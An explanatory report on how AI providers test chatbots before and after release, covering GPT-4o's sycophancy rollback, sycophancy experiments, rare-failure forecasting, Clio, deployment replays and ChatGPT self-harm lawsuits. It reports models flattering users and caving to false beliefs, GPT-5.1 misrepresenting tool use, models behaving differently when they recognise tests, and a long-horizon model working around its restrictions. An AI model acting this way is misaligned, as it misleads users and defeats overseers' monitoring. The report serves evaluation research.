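Expert testers also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks", and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. However, employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true, since a Slack discussion is not a formal objection in a release review.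 But if the employees are right, OpenAI's public account understates how specific the warning was.

Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version while others kept the old one. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns. According to the New York Times, a handful of candidate versions reached this stage. The one OpenAI later released did best because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

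The A/B test missed the fault, even though it used real users, because it measured what they liked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs up and then counted thumbs up to see whether the training had worked. A model that has learned to win approval, whether by being useful or by flattering people, will do well in such a test. If a provider then picks the most popular of several candidate models, it may select for flattery a second time. A larger test would not have solved the problem, because it would only have measured approval more precisely.

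People quickly complained about a model that test users had liked. One likely reason for the difference is that a person in an A/B test sees one reply at a time and has no particular reason to look for a pattern. After the release, people could compare absurd replies in public and explain what was wrong with them. The complaints also came from the most vocal users, and many others may have kept liking the update until OpenAI withdrew it.

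### Why OpenAI overruled its testers

The update had good results, but a few experts had vague misgivings about it. OpenAI released it anyway, citing positive signals from people who had tried the model, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the expert testers.

The expert testers' impressions were close to the only relevant evidence OpenAI had about sycophancy. The offline evaluations did not track it, and the A/B test tended to reward it, so it made little sense to weigh the testers' impressions against good results about other things. This is easier to see afterwards. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and experts who look hard at any new version will probably find something they dislike.

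OpenAI also had a commercial reason to trust the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the company. Nobody has shown that this was the deciding factor in releasing the update, but a version that brought people back more often would have been hard to reject.

### How people rate flattery in experiments

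OpenAI's explanation assumes that people give higher ratings to replies that flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,604 participants. The version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third experiment, which brought the total to 2,405 participants.

They first measured how often models take the user's side. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the 11 models tested said the poster was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. One of the models was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, so the tendency is older than the April update.

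In two of the experiments, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a chatbot instructed to take either the participant's side or the opposite one.

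Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live chats, they also said they were 13 per cent more likely to use the model again for similar questions. After these chats, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot were 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where less was at stake. Some people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot described it as "objective" or "fair".

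The experiments' design weakens the result as evidence about flattery. The researchers told the disagreeing chatbot to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may reflect a dislike of being condemned. The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that all their participants lived in the United States.

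Still, the experiments make OpenAI's explanation more credible. Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure over a great many replies, so a consistent preference as small as 9 per cent can greatly change a model's behaviour.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to block launches over behaviour such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It planned to try some updates on volunteers first, since they could describe problems as well as click a rating, and to announce even small updates with their known limitations. These promises address the April mistakes fairly directly, but outsiders can't see how OpenAI weighs its testers' doubts against a good A/B result.

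GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. To train it, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real ChatGPT traffic, and used the score as a reward signal. In offline evaluations, where a lower score is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the version that reasons at length before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, the main GPT-5 model produced sycophantic replies 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75 per cent less often for paying ones.

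These are OpenAI's own figures. The A/B test measured sycophancy directly this time, which is an improvement on April. The evaluation may still be circular, as it was before, because OpenAI trained the model on a sycophancy score and then reported its sycophancy scores. A model can learn to score well with a particular grader without its behavior improving as much as its scores.

Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI still faced the pressure that had helped produce the April update, and it also let customers choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "friendly" or "candid".

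Sycophancy was also a problem outside OpenAI. When Anthropic tested its own and OpenAI's models in 2025, it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except OpenAI's o3.

### What tests of 2026 models show

Recent models do well on short tests. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), 22 of 24 sycophancy rates on such tests were zero, which suggests that the tests had become too easy to show differences between the models. But on ten of the Reddit disputes in which the poster was at fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 still gave sycophantic answers to five under ordinary prompting.

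The results also depend on what counts as sycophancy. Anthropic defines it as unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that on Anthropic's own scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and the earlier Opus 5 averaged 1.77. Both scores are low, but a model that avoids unprompted praise can still give way when a user keeps arguing.

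*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this. One model played a stubborn user who held a false belief, never conceded, and made a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. The questions rested either on a factual error, such as the belief that traffic lights detect cars by weight, or on a stereotype. A model failed if it stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each model failed within 5 and within 25 turns.

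| Model | Factual error, 5 turns | Factual error, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

Ignorance explains only a small part of this. On the factual questions, each model did not give the right answer at first in 2 to 8 of its 100 conversations, and the table counts these as failures. This never happened on the stereotype questions. Where the researchers could read a model's intermediate reasoning, it still contained the correct answer in 50 to 89 per cent of the cases they analysed in which the reply gave way to the user. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to correct the user, but the reply left the correction out.

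Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so these rates probably overstate how often models give in to users in ordinary use. The judge was also a model, Claude Sonnet 5, which assessed its own conversations along with the others. A person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88. Other evidence suggests that model judges are better at measuring the amount of sycophancy than at identifying its type. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), two model judges scored 5,000 replies for sycophancy and their scores closely matched (a correlation of 0.95), but each judge put only about 58 per cent of the replies into the correct category out of five.

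The rise in failures between the fifth and twenty-fifth turns matters more for testing than the exact rates. GPT-5.6 Terra gave way on none of the stereotype questions within five turns, so it would have scored perfectly on a five-turn test, but by the twenty-fifth turn it had given way on a fifth of them.

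## How real conversations are turned into tests

A model can also pass a test because the test contains too few conversations. Suppose the model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, and a tester runs *n* of them independently. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result still leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

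Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a result with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03 per cent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, that rate would mean 300,000 failures a day. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

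### Test prompts and real prompts

A provider could run three million tests, since software can write and grade them. Making the tests resemble real use is harder. The 3/*n* bound holds for the public only if the test conversations are a random sample of the public's conversations, and most tests are not. For example, OpenAI builds one set of test prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly. The resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", according to the system card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking*.

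Hard prompts are good for finding weak points, but they can mislead a provider about whether a fault is becoming more common. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe replies about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent on the hard prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in ChatGPT itself, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in medicine, where real questions often differ greatly from academic test sets.

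A closed-access provider already has a better sample in its own logs. But the logs contain millions of private conversations, far more than its staff could read even if users didn't mind.

### How Clio finds unexpected uses

Anthropic built Clio to find out what people do with Claude without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five stages:

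1. A language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. Software records simpler facts, such as the number of turns.
2. Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then sorts the embeddings into clusters.
3. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description.
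4. A model arranges the clusters, of which there may be thousands, into a hierarchy.
5. Analysts browse the hierarchy or a map of the clusters, and can colour the map by language, growth or how often Claude refused.

Clio put a request for a caption for a video about small-business marketing into a cluster about social media captions, within a broader group about digital marketing. Nobody had to define either category in advance, which is Clio's main advantage over a benchmark. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio can process 100,000 conversations for only $48.81.

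Clio protects privacy at several steps. The models that write the summaries and descriptions have instructions to leave out private details. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. Finally, another model removes any descriptions that still contain private information.

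Anthropic tested these measures on 5,000 conversations. About 10 per cent of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. The share fell to about 1.5 per cent in the summaries and to zero in the cluster descriptions. Anthropic used a model to do the scoring, and it had been right 98 per cent of the time on a separate set of 1,237 examples. The test measured accidental leaks, not how much a deliberate attacker could extract.

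To measure Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94 per cent to the right topic, against 5 per cent for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84 per cent on a similar set of harmful or unethical conversations, the material that matters most for controlling misuse. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the quality of these conversations, which was lower because the model that wrote them was evasive.

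Anthropic used Clio to find several kinds of abuse. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were automated and coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. In a second case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play. In a third, Anthropic found accounts reselling access to Claude.

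Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers. It compared how often they flagged each cluster of conversations with how worrying a model judged those conversations to be. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with job applications and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' fighting strength. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A provider can turn findings like these directly into tests, because they show which harmless requests its classifiers flag and which harmful ones they miss.

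The privacy figures do not cover Anthropic's use of Clio to look for misuse, however. For that work, the company switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and the results can be traced to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see them. Clio could hardly find abusers otherwise, but telling users that it shows only anonymous patterns leaves out this use.

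Clio is also of little use against rare events, because one person who asks for help with a terrible crime does not form a cluster. OpenAI's LASER method addresses this problem by combining simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating.

### Forecasting failures from the worst test prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict rare failures from tests in which no failure had occurred. Their method relies on the randomness in how a model chooses its words, which means that a prompt refused on the first attempt may draw a harmful answer on the five-hundredth. For each prompt, they measured the probability of a harmful reply, which they call the elicitation probability, instead of recording a single pass or fail.

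Most prompts have probabilities close to zero, so the risk is concentrated in the worst few. The method ranks the test prompts and asks how quickly the probability rises towards the top of the ranking. Let *p* be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, suggests that for the worst prompts this score should lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of *n*:

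ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest-scoring test prompts and extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release. Along that line, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor every time *n* grows tenfold. In the invented example below, a tester has run 1,000 prompts, and the factor is 1.5.

| How rare the prompt is | −ln *p* | Chance of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
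| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 13% |

A tester who has never seen a harmful reply can still expect that, among 100,000 such prompts, one will draw a harmful reply about one time in eight.

Prompts that rarely produce a harmful reply can also add up to a substantial risk. If every prompt gets one reply, and prompt *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of producing a harmful one, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). For a million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance, this is about 63 per cent.

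Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. Some misses were much larger, and the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler statistical model, used for comparison, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for their method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they can lead a provider to release a model it should have held back.

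Most of these experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute but is a narrower measure than the probability of a useful harmful answer. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

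The forecasts assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution. That may hold for ordinary users if the provider draws its test prompts from past conversations, but it is doubtful for attackers, who change their prompts when they see what the model refuses. The experiments also used at most 500,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue to billions, but nobody has checked, because that would take billions of replies.

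A successor, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), estimates the same kind of risk more efficiently. It first estimates the risk of each test query, then calculates the probability that at least one of *n* unseen queries exceeds a chosen danger level. If *F* is the share of queries below that level, this probability is 1 − *F*ⁿ. The researchers tested the method on 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, using 30 per cent of the total to predict the other 70 per cent. The estimates could model the risk of the unseen queries, but that set was only a little more than twice the size of the first, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work when predicting from thousands of queries to billions.

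### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI takes a more direct approach and runs the new model on conversations that people have already had. It published an early version in December 2025 under the name "production evaluations". In the 2026 version, which it calls deployment simulation, the procedure is as follows:

1. OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. It keeps everything that came before each message and deletes everything after it.
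2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI does not yet track.
4. A grader, which is another model with fixed instructions, counts each known kind of misbehaviour. These counts are the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader counts misbehaviour in real conversations, and OpenAI compares the two figures.

Williams and colleagues applied this to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information first and used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to train on their data. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from forbidden sexual content to lying about the use of tools. The table gives the rates of seven of these per 100,000 replies.

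| Type of content | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. For types of forbidden content whose real rate changed by at least half, the forecast got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the hard prompts. The one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where both methods predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

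For GPT-5.4, the replay beat the simplest forecast, that nothing would change, in only 11 of 20 categories, and not on average. It beat that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least half. Providers most need to know about these categories, but they can't identify them with certainty until after the release.

OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release, so that it could not adjust them to fit the outcome. It then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After seeing the results, it found and corrected two errors. Williams and colleagues disclose all this and say that the final comparison with the hard prompts should not count as confirmation of their hypothesis.

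#### Calculator hacking

The audit's best result was detecting a fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI later ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and detected the fault, so the audit would have revealed it before the public release. This was the only significant new misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT conversations over the period. Because it is a single, fairly common fault found in retrospect, it is weak evidence that the audit would catch other faults.

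The same fault produced the largest error for GPT-5.4. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and prompts were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulation, such as tools behaving differently than in ChatGPT. These simulation differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI can probably fix much of this with better engineering, but until it does, a low forecast is weak evidence that a fault involving tools is rare.

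#### What a replay can miss

OpenAI says that replaying conversations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service with a billion messages a day, such behaviour could still occur up to 5,000 times daily. OpenAI's audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies found no new type of misbehaviour, so it concluded that none was more common than about 0.003 per cent. The 3/*n* bound would give a figure about seven times lower. OpenAI was more cautious because it assumed that its audit might overlook a fault that appeared fewer than ten times, and it allowed for up to ten new types at once.

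The new model also writes only one reply in each conversation. The sample includes long conversations, but the old model wrote all the earlier replies. The test might therefore miss faults that develop as the new model responds to its own earlier replies, such as Bing Chat's drift into a hostile tone. OpenAI simulated several turns in preliminary experiments but saw no meaningful improvement in its forecasts.

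A company that tests with real prompts must also choose what to measure, as OpenAI had already learned when its A/B test of the GPT-4o update rewarded flattery. Graders make mistakes too. *GPT-5.5 The System Card*, an outside commentary, notes that GPT-5.5 pretended to be human and gave overconfident answers more often than its predecessor on prompts that resembled real traffic. OpenAI suggested that the grader might have produced more false positives for the new model and said it would investigate. The commentary argues that a company without time to check its test should assume the worst, which seems right when the test is meant to inform a release.

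Outsiders can run a rougher version of this test with public data. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, gathered from people who agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 of these conversations, its forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. OpenAI cautions that people now use AI differently, so old conversations may not reveal current faults.

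### When a model recognises a test

A large and representative test can still mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. A model that reasons "this looks like a safety test" may refuse a request it would have granted to a customer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

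Artificial tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the conventional tests as tests. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer in a file called "solution". It classified only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations as tests. When it classified a real conversation as a test, this was often because the user was trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

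They also counted how often the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before its replies considered who might be overseeing or grading it. This happened in 62 to 76 per cent of the alignment tests, 0.12 per cent of real conversations and 0.08 per cent of replayed ones. A replay gives the model few clues that it is being tested because a real person wrote the prompt for a real purpose, with the spelling mistakes, missing context and changes of subject that test writers tend to leave out.

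The comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations with GPT-5.2, so the earlier replies in each conversation were in the model's own style. In an actual forecast, those replies come from the model's predecessor, and a more capable model might notice the difference. The counts also miss anything the model recognises but doesn't write down, and OpenAI acknowledges that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

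### Release to employees first

Chats are relatively easy to replay, but the work of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools, is harder. An agent might make hundreds of tool calls that read files, change code or contact other computers. OpenAI can't let an untested model repeat these calls on live systems, because it could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict, so it has another model imitate the tools. OpenAI gives this second model the original record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A third model tried to tell real records from simulated ones. With this help, the simulated record passed for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, when 50 per cent would mean that the third model couldn't tell them apart. Without this help, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

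Before its staff began to rely on GPT-5.5, OpenAI used about 120,000 records of their work with GPT-5.4 to forecast how the new model would behave inside the company. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned in most categories.

A company can also release a model to its employees before releasing it to the public. In July 2026 OpenAI described a limited internal release of a long-horizon model, one that works on a task for a long time with little supervision. The company paused the release to build new safeguards. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi praised the pause and the detailed public account of it. As he read it, though, the model would work around its instructions and restrictions when they got in the way of an assigned task. He doubted that a company could rely for long on monitoring to catch such attempts, because the models would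 get better at them.

An internal release can reveal faults that a replay of single replies would miss, because employees use the model for real work and see what it does over hours. The provider can also stop the model without cutting off any customers. But employees are few and mostly technical, and, like hired testers, they are a poor substitute for people who misuse a model or confide in it. Pausing the model at this stage protects the public from the faults that employees find, but the company's own systems are exposed while employees use it.

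### Uses and users that the logs leave out

Past conversations cannot show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. Anthropic had tested the feature and tried to map its risks, but accepted that it could not anticipate them all, so it ran Clio on a large sample of the first real uses and adjusted its safeguards afterwards. Users also adapt gradually. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues observe that doctors and the public change their prompts and expectations as they get used to a new model.

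OpenAI found that changes in what people asked caused less error than flaws in the simulation. That is encouraging for successive versions of a similar product, but Williams and colleagues warn against applying the finding to a sudden jump in what models can do. They also found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next. More recent conversations would therefore probably give better forecasts, although OpenAI's changes to system prompts may account for some of the variation.

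Many customers are missing from the samples. Clio's published results leave out all business customers. For safety investigations, Anthropic also runs Clio on some API traffic, but not on the traffic of trusted organisations with zero data retention agreements. OpenAI's ChatGPT replays left out Enterprise and API customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everyone who had opted out of training.

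These gaps matter because businesses use the same models for different work. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) warns that a single overall measure may not reflect how a model behaves in each task, such as when teachers plan lessons or programmers write software. A failure rate from consumer chats may therefore be wrong for a hospital or a bank, however many chats the provider replays. The hospital or bank could replay its own records with the new model and send the provider only the resulting rates. It would probably have to do so without seeing the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not publish. In the WildChat experiment, the average error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 2.5 when the grader saw that reasoning and 3.1 when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

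## What OpenAI detected and did about ChatGPT users at risk of suicide or violence

A provider may log and flag conversations that suggest a risk of suicide or violence and still fail to prevent a death. In California, a 16-year-old boy died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents say OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages. In British Columbia, an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026, about eight months after OpenAI banned her account over violent conversations. OpenAI had not told the police.

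### The flagged messages in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, according to the *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group. In December he allegedly told the chatbot that he was having suicidal thoughts, and in March he attempted suicide. He died on 11 April 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court for wrongful death and violations of product safety laws. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025).

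The parents also allege that OpenAI's software detected much of this as it happened. According to figures from their complaint listed by Tech Policy Press, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. The Center for Humane Technology adds that flags on the account increased tenfold while ChatGPT kept the conversation going. The *First Amended Complaint* describes a decline that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped".

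A confidence score estimates whether a message contains self-harm content, not whether the writer is about to die. The count of ChatGPT's mentions doesn't separate encouragement from advice to call a suicide helpline, since both contain the word "suicide". The flags are more telling because they all came from one account. Any one flag might be a false positive, but it is very unlikely that all 23 flags with over 90 per cent confidence were.

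The software also seems to have judged items one at a time. According to the parents, OpenAI's classifier for harmful content, the Moderation API, gave the last photograph Adam sent a self-harm risk score of 0 per cent, although ChatGPT had months of context by then (Courthouse News). If that is right, a system that added up the earlier flags would have treated the photograph very differently.

In court in November 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). That history is relevant to whether ChatGPT caused his death. The referrals help OpenAI less, because they also suggest that ChatGPT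 detected the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

The parents want the court to make OpenAI verify users' ages, give parents control over minors' accounts and automatically end any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm. They also allege that Altman moved up GPT-4o's 2024 release to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times (2025)).

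### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI has acknowledged that some of ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so the model may respond well when a user first mentions suicide but badly when they mention it again much later. This is a serious weakness for people who repeatedly turn to ChatGPT in distress.

A limit on turns, like the one Microsoft put on Bing Chat, does little harm when someone is looking for a film, but it could cut off a person in crisis mid-conversation. The Raines' proposal to end conversations about suicide methods carries the same risk. But ending the conversation would guarantee that the model stops giving harmful answers in it, which better training can't guarantee.

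OpenAI chose to improve ChatGPT's replies to users at risk. In September 2025 it said it had begun routing some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently. It also planned stronger protections for teenagers and a way for users to add trusted contacts (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

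### How many users show signs of crisis

Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added together. Based on 800 million weekly users, the Australian Psychological Society estimated that 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania.

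To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe the signs of each problem and what good and bad replies look like. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions, which OpenAI then used to identify conversations showing these problems in real traffic. OpenAI called the results an initial analysis and warned that they could change significantly as its methods and its users' behaviour changed.

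The estimates are sensitive to small errors because the conversations are so rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless users would produce an estimate of about 0.1 per cent even if nobody was in crisis, and OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania was lower than that. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases, but it did not publish its detector's error rates with the estimates. The detector also misses people who show no signs in what they write. The true numbers could therefore be higher or lower, though even a tenth of 1.2 million would be 120,000 people.

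### How much the replies improved

OpenAI measured the October update in three ways. It estimated how much less often replies in real traffic fell short of its guidelines. It had clinicians compare the new model's replies with GPT-4o's in difficult conversations. It also used automated tests to score the new model and the 15 August version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 hard conversations in each area.

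| Area | Fewer bad replies in real traffic | Fewer bad replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Share of acceptable replies in automated tests, August and October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

All of these figures are OpenAI's own. The automated scores rose the most in two of the three areas, perhaps partly because OpenAI used the same taxonomies to train the model and to judge it. The comparison by clinicians is less circular, but the clinicians agreed with one another in only 71 to 77 per cent of cases, so there is no exact standard for a good reply to someone in crisis.

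The figures for real traffic are also relative, and OpenAI did not give the starting rate. If a model used to give a bad reply in 10 of every 100 difficult conversations, a 65 per cent reduction would still leave 3.5. For long conversations, OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable on a new set of hard cases. This addresses the weakness it had acknowledged, although up to one in twenty of those cases could still go wrong.

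OpenAI measured the more recent fall in forbidden self-harm content, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, when it tested its replay method. That fall isn't directly comparable with the 2025 percentages, which cover only sensitive conversations and count any reply that falls short of the guidelines. All these measurements concern what ChatGPT writes. They don't show whether fewer people went on to harm themselves, which OpenAI usually can't find out.

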